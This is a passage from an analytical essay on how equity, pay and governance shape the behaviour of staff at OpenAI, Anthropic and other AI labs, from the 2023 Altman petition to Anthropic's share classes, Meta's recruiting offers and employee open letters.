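When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The offer valued the company at about $86 billion, nearly three times the roughly $29 billion it was valued at earlier that year.

Suppose an engineer had vested profit participation units worth $3 million at the new price. If the sale had fallen through and investors had gone back to the earlier valuation, her units would have been worth about $1 million. If her colleagues had all left for Microsoft, the units would probably have been worth nothing, because they were claims on future profits and the company would have had no one left to earn any.

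Microsoft's offer might not have covered that loss. Scott's short post promised to match people's compensation, which could mean only their yearly pay or also the gains on units they already held. The difference would have mattered little to a recent hire, but it was worth up to $3 million to the engineer.

None of this happened, because the sale went ahead after Altman's return and closed early in 2024. OpenAI also opened it to former employees, according to The Information.

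### Five explanations for one letter

The simplest explanation for the petition is that staff wanted their money. They may also have been loyal to Altman, angry about a decision nobody had explained, afraid that the company and its mission would collapse, or under pressure from colleagues. All five explanations predict that most people would sign, so the signing rate of about 96 per cent hardly helps to choose between them. They differ more on who would sign early and who would hold out.

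| Explanation | Who should sign most readily | Who should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with large gains on their units | New hires whose units had not yet risen in value |
| Loyalty to Altman | People who had worked closely with him | People who distrusted him |
| Anger at an unexplained decision | People who knew nothing of the reasons | People who knew the reasons |
| Fear of collapse | People who expected their colleagues to leave | People who thought OpenAI could survive without Altman |
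| Pressure from colleagues | People whose teammates had already signed | People who could abstain without anyone noticing |

Even a full list of names would be of limited help, because only about 30 people didn't sign. Suppose half the staff had large holdings, half had small ones, and everyone who didn't sign had small holdings. Then 100 per cent of staff with large holdings signed, compared with 92 per cent of those with small ones, which is the largest gap possible with an even split. Some of the 30 may also have been ill or travelling.

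### What hiring dates show

Outsiders can roughly check one part of the money explanation. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023 and about 770 in November, so at least 395 of them had joined that year. New staff then had to wait a year before any units vested, so these recent hires should have had none to sell in the tender offer. Even if all 30 or so employees who did not sign were recent hires, about 365 of the 395 did sign.

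So roughly half the signatures came from people who could not have been hoping to cash out in the coming sale. This counts against the popular explanation that staff signed to save the tender offer, but these people could still have had a financial motive. Someone who joined in the spring had unvested units that had nearly tripled in value, and would have lost that gain if OpenAI had collapsed.

A better test would be to compare people who joined in the last few weeks before the crisis with people who joined in the spring, if OpenAI had set the later grants at the new $86 billion price. The later group would have had no gains to protect, and Microsoft had offered to match their pay. If they signed as quickly as the spring group, the gains probably made little difference. OpenAI should have the hiring and grant records for this comparison, and whoever ran the petition may know the order of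 the signatures, but nobody has published it.

### Accounts from people who were there

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that staff had come to believe that either Altman would return at once with a new board or the company would be destroyed. In her view, some supported his return because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their team or didn't want to lose their jobs. She also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman. Staff had forced her off the board, so she has an obvious reason to prefer explanations other than that they simply thought her decision was a bad one. But she did not make the easiest charge, that money was their only motive.

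Sutskever is the most informative signatory. On the day the petition appeared, he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Two years later, he testified under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who also signed the petition.

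Ignorance of the reasons for Altman's dismissal doesn't explain why Sutskever and Murati signed the petition, and simple loyalty to him doesn't explain it well either. Fear that OpenAI would collapse is a better explanation, and it matches what Sutskever wrote at the time. But both probably held large stakes in the company, so they may also have wanted to protect those. They were also senior executives with unusual knowledge and unusual reasons to make peace with Altman, so we can't infer much from their motives about why the other 738 or so people signed.

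Sutskever also testified that he hadn't expected the staff to cheer the dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either. If he misjudged them that badly after working with them for eight years, their anger may have had less to do with long-standing devotion to Altman than with how the board handled that weekend. One exchange seems to have particularly alarmed people. The signatories wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever recalled Toner saying something to that effect. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to survive. But to employees it meant that the board might let their jobs, projects and units go all at once.

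In December 2023, Business Insider quoted unnamed employees who said that long-serving staff, who had the most equity and influence, had drafted the letter and called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. One employee felt pressured to sign. The same report described the threat to join Microsoft as largely a bluff, because few people wanted to work there. If the employees' account is right, large holders organised the petition and smaller holders followed. But the people with the most equity had also been there longest, knew Altman best and had the most friends to call, so loyalty could explain the petition equally well.

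Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI more capable than people, was one of the few who didn't sign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that there had been a lot of pressure to sign. He had joined in 2023 and had little or no vested equity, which fits the view that money led staff to sign. But his strong views about safety may also explain why he didn't, and hundreds of other recent hires did sign.

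These accounts make it very likely that fear of collapse and pressure from colleagues both played a part. Money probably did too, particularly among the people who organised the letter. Nobody can say how many signatures it accounts for, because almost everything staff cared about during those few days depended on the company surviving, whether they believed in OpenAI's mission or wanted to sell their units.

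If the directors had guaranteed the tender offer at an $86 billion valuation under a new chief executive, and several hundred people had then withdrawn their names from the petition, money would have been the likely reason they had signed. Nobody made that guarantee, and the directors may not have been able to, since the buyers could have refused to pay.

### A veto without votes

Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, points out that share ownership is control only in a legal sense, because a company consists of people and it is hard to make them do what they don't want to do. OpenAI's directors had complete legal authority to choose a chief executive, but they could not make 740 people work for the one they chose. Staff who can leave together therefore hold an informal veto over some of a board's decisions, because their leaving would do the company too much damage.

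The risk of signing depends on how many others have signed. Suppose an employee with $1 million in unvested units is deciding whether to sign. If only ten people have signed, she might put her chance of being dismissed for signing at 20 per cent, an expected loss of $200,000. If 700 have signed, the board can't dismiss them all, so she might put the chance at 0.1 per cent, an expected loss of $1,000. (These probabilities are invented.) Not signing also becomes riskier as the number grows, since Altman may return and colleagues will know who held out. This helps to explain how 500 signatures became more than 700 in a day. It also makes the last 200 signatures weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first 200.

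The letter said only that staff might leave, so signing it committed nobody to anything. Leaving en masse would have destroyed the value of their own units. It would have made financial sense for an employee if she thought the units were already nearly worthless without Altman, or if Microsoft would make up the loss. The directors gave way before staff had to decide whether to leave.

The staff's threat to leave was far more believable because of Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use much of its technology. The staff could have resumed similar work there fairly quickly. Few companies have a partner that could take in their entire workforce in a week.

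The same offer would be much harder to make to Anthropic's staff today. A company that wanted to hire all of them without their losing money would have to replace about $85 billion in unvested RSUs. Large unvested holdings therefore weaken a threat of mass resignation, even though they give staff a shared reason to make one. But staff may be able to veto a decision without everyone threatening to leave. If a few dozen researchers are essential to the next model, a rival could afford to compensate them, and a board would have to take their departure seriously.

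Staff could in principle use the same power to stop a reckless launch, but owning shares makes some causes easier to organise around than others. Every shareholder has a financial reason to sign a petition that would protect the share price. Signing a petition to delay a profitable model would go against that interest, so organisers would have to rely on conviction alone, and staff differ more in their convictions than in their financial interests. Only a small minority of staff signed the July 2026 appeal for an international framework, the closest thing to such a petition so far. The gap in support between that appeal and the 2023 petition fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a distant policy question is also much less urgent than the possible collapse of one's employer within a week.

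OpenAI has since changed its legal structure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

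The committee's power is more specific than any the 2023 board had, and staff would probably accept a halted release more readily than the unexplained dismissal of a popular leader. But the earlier board had legal authority too, and it still failed. If the committee halted a model on which a large share sale depended, it would need the staff to keep working, and its members would have to withstand the kind of pressure that made the last board give in within four days. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, also told Stokel-Walker that many of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, which should help a little.

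### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic divides its votes among five classes of share, and three of the five carry no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
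| F | A company formed by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus to show that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, that vote follows the split among Class A holders. Only then would the ordinary shares that staff own carry much weight in an election. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

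The trust has places for five financially disinterested trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the decision to release a dangerous model go to the board.

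### What employees can vote on

Class E is unusual because it gives staff a formal vote that doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, so a researcher who has sold all her ordinary shares could still vote. Anthropic describes the class on the opening pages of its prospectus as voting "only on certain limited matters", but doesn't list them there. Popular AI calls them "specified protections", which suggests that staff can help to block certain changes but not propose their own. Class E does not elect directors, since the trust and the general vote fill all seven seats. It probably doesn't let staff vote on individual products or training runs either, since those would not normally be called protections.

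A change to the trust itself would matter most. Mowshowitz claims that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but he gives this only one line, and the details make a big difference.

Founders and staff can't "overrule" the trust's directors by outvoting them in an ordinary board meeting when every seat is full, because employees have no votes there and the trust's four directors outnumber the other three. In early October 2026, however, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force. The trust therefore had no working majority at that point, and the founders didn't need the employees' help to overrule its directors.

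It more likely means that founders and staff could together change or abolish the trust's powers. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The company said at the time that, as a failsafe, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing an academic paper, that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Loops found no such override in the charter that applied before the listing, which required the trust's own agreement to convert its special shares into ordinary ones. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

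A listing makes that kind of failsafe awkward, because if ordinary shareholders kept the power to abolish the trust, anyone who bought enough stock on the Nasdaq could try to use it. Giving the decision to the founders and employees instead would keep it among people who are supposed to believe in the mission. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares with votes but no economic rights, and it would make Mowshowitz's claim correct. But this is an inference from the design, so the claim is plausible but not settled. It is consistent with Stokel-Walker's report that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

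If the founders need the employees in order to overrule the trust, Class E would both threaten the trustees and protect them from the founders. Suppose the trust's directors halted a model and the founders wanted to remove the trust's power in response. The founders would have to persuade employees with a lot of money at stake. The employees would probably agree if they cared mainly about the share price, but if they cared mainly about the mission, they could refuse without resigning.

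The required majority would then matter as much as the voters' motives. If changing the trust took half of the employee votes, the thousands of people who joined in the past two years could probably approve the change themselves. If it took 85 per cent, about 800 dissenters out of 5,300 could block it, assuming one vote each, and the early staff from the AI safety community might be enough on their own. A secret ballot would remove some of the pressure that helped produce 740 signatures at OpenAI.

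Employees may never need a formal vote to influence who runs Anthropic. The company's trustees can replace the directors they elect, and those directors could join in dismissing Dario Amodei, but only the staff can decide whether to keep working afterwards. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic has insulated itself from pressure by outside investors. Investors had no votes over OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but the company's workforce wanted the same outcome as they did. Anthropic's share classes do not prevent its staff and investors from siding together in the same way.

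## Mission against money in the contest for AI researchers

Whether Anthropic's staff would side with its investors depends partly on why they took the job. Many people at AI companies say they came for the mission. If that is true, they are willing to accept less money for work that serves a purpose they believe in, and a large stake might not sway them much. Meta provided a rough test in the summer of 2025, when it offered researchers at other AI companies very large sums to leave.

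### What a shared purpose is worth

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who can't observe how hard an employee works and so pays her a bonus if a project succeeds. Some employees also value success for its own sake, as a doctor does when a patient recovers. In the model, effort equals the bonus plus the value the employee puts on success. An employer matched with someone who shares its mission can therefore get the same effort for a smaller bonus.

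If a profit-seeking rival offers a bonus of *B* and the employee values the mission's success at *m*, her employer must offer at least *B* − *m* to keep her. The discount is a fixed sum, not a percentage. An engineer who values the mission's success at $2 million will turn down a $3 million bonus elsewhere for $1 million from her current employer. If the rival raises its bonus to $100 million, her employer must offer $98 million. In this model, mission motivation therefore settles contests between similar offers but hardly matters when a rival offers many times more. The employer can afford to keep her only if success is worth at least as much to her and the employer combined as it is to the rival.

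The model doesn't account for employees who think the rival's project is harmful. A researcher who believes Meta's work is dangerous might refuse to join it for any sum.

Mission-motivated employees also want their own project to succeed. If a researcher believes the mission requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, caring more about the mission will make her more eager to finish the next model. So even proof that staff don't care about money wouldn't show that they would welcome a delay.

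### Who took Meta's offers

According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta offered researchers up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The offers included cash bonuses and compensation for the shares researchers would forfeit by leaving their employers. OpenAI's retention bonuses that year were one response to this competition.

The most quoted figure, a $100 million signing bonus, came from Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, was losing staff to Meta. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had been given $100 million to sign. Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* mentions a package of more than $200 million, based on press reports. The offers were clearly very large, but few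 of the exact sums are reliable.

Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that at least seven people from OpenAI accepted offers from Meta. Altman said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had done so, though he had an interest in saying this. Dario Amodei said, without giving numbers, that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic, though "not for lack of trying", and that some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

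Some researchers refused Meta's offers and later joined the company. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after Zuckerberg met him. The larger offer seems to have persuaded him, although the meeting may also have changed his view of the job. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that the Wall Street Journal said could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, on terms that aren't public.

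Others accepted but soon left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits did so, some of them for OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.ai, and Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, left for OpenAI in June 2026. A researcher who is already very rich may care more about computing power, status or control over the work than about another large payment. But shares in OpenAI before its listing were also attractive, so these moves don't show that money had stopped mattering.

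### Why Anthropic didn't match the offers

Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level with set pay and doesn't negotiate. Entrepreneur reports that Amodei told all staff on Slack that the company would not make exceptions for people with outside offers. Burleigh quotes him as saying that an engineer shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit her name. Amodei also said that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" and that this couldn't be bought.

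His refusal would have made business sense even at a company with no mission. If Anthropic had paid one person $100 million to stay, hundreds of others would have had a reason to seek an offer from Meta. But in Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer who refuses to match such offers loses people. If most of the people with offers stayed, either they valued the mission at tens of millions of dollars each or something else made up for the money they turned down.

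### What a refusal was worth

Their shares could have made up the difference. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion when Meta made its offers, and a grant from around that time was worth roughly 20 times as much at the listing price. The table compares staying at Anthropic with accepting a $100 million offer, ignoring tax, salaries and later grants. It includes only unvested shares, because employees who leave keep their vested ones.

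| Unvested shares in mid-2025 | Rise needed to match $100 million | Value after a 20-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100-fold | $20 million |
| $5 million | 20-fold | $100 million |
| $20 million | 5-fold | $400 million |

The researcher with $20 million in unvested shares did four times better by refusing Meta's offer. A fivefold rise, rather than a 20-fold one, would have been enough to match the offer, and Anthropic's valuation had risen by more than that by early 2026. Meta's compensation for forfeited shares wouldn't have changed this much if it covered only their value on the day she left. Someone who cared only about money and expected the shares to rise enough would have refused, as would a devoted employee.

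The researcher with $1 million in unvested shares gave up $80 million by refusing, even in the best case. That would be strong evidence of a motive other than money, though the motive could be loyalty to her team or distaste for Meta. Amodei didn't say how many of those who refused were in her position.

Turning down Meta therefore doesn't show that someone with a lot of unvested shares is indifferent to money. People at Thinking Machines also refused Meta, which complicates the mission explanation because the company had no comparable safety mission but did have young shares that might rise sharply in value. Their refusals didn't last. Axios reports that by August 2026 four of the company's co-founders had left within a year, and Fortune (2026) suggests that young labs struggled partly because they couldn't offer many people the cash that larger companies could.

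Better evidence comes from people who give up their shares and say they are leaving the industry, as Jacob Coxon did. A researcher who turned down Meta and then moved to a university or nonprofit would also provide useful evidence.

People who join Anthropic now could provide another test. A 20-fold rise from $1.5 trillion would make the company worth $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody can sensibly count on one. If someone turns down a much higher offer to join at this valuation, mission is a more plausible reason than it was in 2025. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Those messages would be more convincing if they included the rejected offers, because naming a worthy reason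 is easy and may please a new boss.

### What retention figures measure

Anthropic's supporters often cite its success in keeping staff. The two main comparisons measure different things:

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Research and engineering hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

The first set comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which measured how many people hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two years. It used self-reported LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so the Meta figure covers the whole company. SignalFire published the results in May 2025, before Meta's largest offers, so they can't show how well anyone resisted those offers.

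Anthropic's retention figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The company was tiny then, and if the sample included 100 of these people, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind would be two people. The gap with OpenAI is harder to dismiss. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, but it noted that some imbalance is normal for a fashionable new startup.

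The second set comes from the data company Zeki, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in technical roles at ten companies. DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025.

A fast-growing company scores well on this ratio even if its people leave as often as anyone else's. Zeki found that research and engineering staff grew by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 27 per cent at DeepMind. If each had lost a tenth of its staff in a year, Anthropic would have hired about 16 people per leaver and DeepMind fewer than 4. Growth doesn't explain the whole difference, though. OpenAI grew by 97 per cent a year, and the ratios imply that it lost about 21 per cent of its starting headcount in a year, compared with about 7 per cent at Anthropic. These estimates are rough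 because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years.

Anthropic probably loses fewer people than OpenAI. This may be because its staff believe in its mission, but people would also stay if leaving meant forfeiting a lot of money.

The destinations of staff who left DeepMind show slightly more clearly what attracts people. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Meta's share would be surprisingly close to Anthropic's if mission were the main attraction. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left for several reasons, including cash from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. Zeki's researchers also thought that tighter rules on publishing research had made DeepMind less attractive to scientists.

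### Whether newer staff came for the money

In February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had done very well at making sure "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). A single unnamed source told Axios that by August Amodei was worried that new people were coming for the money. He may have changed his mind as the listing approached, or been more candid in private.

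Many people online found the worry funny. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, including OpenAI (The Next Web). Such high pay creates a difficulty for the company, because lower pay would have put off people who don't care about the mission. Besley and Ghatak avoid this problem by assuming that employers can tell perfectly which applicants are motivated, whereas Anthropic has to ask them.

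Anthropic has also hired many people quickly. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, about half the staff joined in 2026, when the value of the shares was already well known. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

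Anthropic's staff had different reasons for being there even before the money arrived. Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, when the office held about forty people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was really cool, and there was an awkward pause. When the company brought in a sushi chef, a co-founder complained on Slack that they weren't there to get rich and that he would rather serve rice and beans. Vendrov reconstructed these conversations from memory and warns that they show only one junior employee's experience. But they suggest that hiring people who love building things, whatever the danger, may matter as much as hiring people who love money.

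The mission can also change after people join. Besley and Ghatak expect staff to lose motivation if an employer moves away from the purpose they signed up for. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company blamed competition and a lack of regulation. An early employee who cared about that pledge now has less reason to stay, other than her shares, while a new hire who never expected it has lost nothing. Tension between early and later staff could therefore grow even if nobody became greedier.

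### Asking candidates about a worthless stock

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, where some have been asked about a safety decision that sends the stock to zero. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that the questions are suggested rather than scripted, so some people remember a stock crash and others a more general choice between safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025.

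Anthropic seems willing to reject people at this stage. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's sales and other commercial roles, said the company was comfortable turning away top candidates who didn't connect with the mission. He also said interviewers needed special training but only 30 days at the company. Employees can therefore start judging whether candidates fit the culture when they have barely absorbed it themselves.

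A question like this works best when applicants don't expect it, but by now any serious applicant can find it in the press. In an invented example, 50 applicants care mainly about the mission and 50 mainly about the money, and 45 of the mission-minded group give a good answer. If the question is unexpected, perhaps 20 of the money-minded group do too, so 69 per cent of those who pass came for the mission. Once everyone has read about the question and rehearsed, perhaps 43 of the money-minded group pass, and the share falls to 51 per cent.

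It may also reject the wrong people. One candidate wrote on Blind that he had honestly said he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Hardly anyone would be happy to lose a fortune, and a company that needs staff to report unwelcome test results should be wary of penalizing candidates who admit it.

Candidates don't yet own shares in the company, so an interview can't test for a self-serving belief that they might form later. A candidate can sincerely say she would accept a financial loss, then feel differently three years later when she has $40 million in shares and a mortgage that depends on them.

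Past sacrifices are harder to fake than statements in an interview. Someone who spent five years in poorly paid safety research when technology companies would have hired her has shown more commitment than she could in an hour's conversation. In Anthropic's early days, a recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as the co-founders had. He couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on it, and he said yes. That pressure makes his answer weaker evidence of his motives, but a binding pledge would at least have cost him money.

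The stock question may still be useful as a warning. Candidates who hear it know before they accept a job that Anthropic might one day choose to make their shares worthless, and some who couldn't bear that may work elsewhere.

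## Staff who speak against their company and keep their shares

Some staff criticise their company in public and keep both their jobs and their shares, whereas those who resign in protest forfeit any shares that have not vested. The staff who stay are the most direct evidence that a stake need not silence people, provided that they could have lost money by speaking. An employee could lose her unvested shares if the company dismisses her, and her shares could fall in value if the company does what she asks. In several well-known episodes, neither risk was large.

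### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, and for protection for people who go public after other routes fail.

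Eight of the letter's thirteen signatories had already left their companies. Four of the other five worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and a letter signed mostly by OpenAI people was unlikely to affect the price of his Alphabet shares.

Former OpenAI staff were bolder, and five of the seven gave their names. Unvested shares keeping people quiet could explain this pattern, but so could fear of managers, and the numbers are tiny. The two former employees who stayed anonymous no longer had unvested shares to lose or managers to fear. They may have worried about their vested units, since OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel those only two weeks earlier.

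Daniel Kokotajlo is the one signatory whose holding is roughly known. He criticised OpenAI just after it had let him keep equity that made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. However, the letter asked for rights rather than product changes, and granting them would hardly have lowered OpenAI's valuation.

### Opposing OpenAI's restructuring

The next group stood to lose more if their side won. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. In a brief filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The judge rejected the brief because it asserted facts and did not help with the legal questions before her.

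OpenAI wanted to replace its unusual profit units with ordinary stock, which investors generally prefer. Twelve former employees, whom the company could no longer dismiss, opposed the change. It isn't clear how many of them still held units, but those who did were probably arguing against their own financial interest.

Former staff and outsiders also wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month. According to Fortune, they argued that ending the nonprofit's control would break a legal duty to the charity's beneficiaries, the public. OpenAI restructured in October, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove directors, which was closer to what the critics wanted than the plan they had opposed. The attorneys general had their own reasons to press for this, so it is hard to judge how much the letter contributed.

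### Google and OpenAI staff during the Pentagon dispute

Far more current staff spoke up in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the US military's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. Staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories gave their names. More than 100 of Google's AI staff separately asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

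The letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). By then, more than 30 people from Google and OpenAI, including Dean, had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

The signatories helped a competitor in court, but they were not clearly acting against their own shares. They argued that the label threatened the whole American AI industry, which includes their employers. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so its staff were defending one of their company's investments.

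Refusing the Pentagon also might not have made OpenAI's shareholders poorer. After OpenAI took the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. An OpenAI engineer who objected could reasonably have thought she was protecting the business.

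Google's staff got less from their protest. When news leaked that spring that Google was about to accept similar terms, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote under his own name that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, which he called "shameful". He left in June. Speaking out was a professional risk for him, but one military contract makes very little difference to Alphabet's share price.

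In 2018, Google's staff won a similar fight. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Google was already a public company then, and its staff could sell their shares much as they can now, so the form of their pay doesn't explain why they won in 2018 and lost in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff lost in 2026 because layoffs had weakened them and Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Some employees in 2026 didn't know about the letter.

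### The letter that chief executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal for an international framework, was the largest of that year's statements by serving staff. The published list reached 1,171 names, and Axios counted more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

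Some signatories are among the richest shareholders in the industry. Dario Amodei and his fellow co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, each with a stake worth about $20 billion at the later listing price. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too. At first sight, this is strong evidence that large holdings don't keep people quiet.

A junior researcher runs little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, which did not call for an immediate slowdown. Any later slowdown would also bind rivals. Some personal comments published beside the letter went further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that going slower would give people time to make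 it go well. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Neither asked his own employer to slow down alone.

### Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon

The best-known case is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon within 90 minutes of the resignation posts in September 2026, about ten weeks before the listing. His shareholding isn't public, but someone in his position presumably had a large sum at stake.

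His estimate of the chance of extinction was less risky to post than his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because the company's leaders discuss the danger of extinction openly. Stanciuc points out that the admission came from the person responsible for the work. But he made it without asking Anthropic to do anything differently.

A warning like Coxon's may not lower the value of his shares. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. An investor who hears "this could kill everyone" may conclude that the company has built something very valuable. Coxon and several of his supporters denied that they were marketing anything, and they were very likely sincere, but a sincere warning can still attract buyers. Two months after the warnings, Anthropic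 still listed at a much higher valuation than it had in May.

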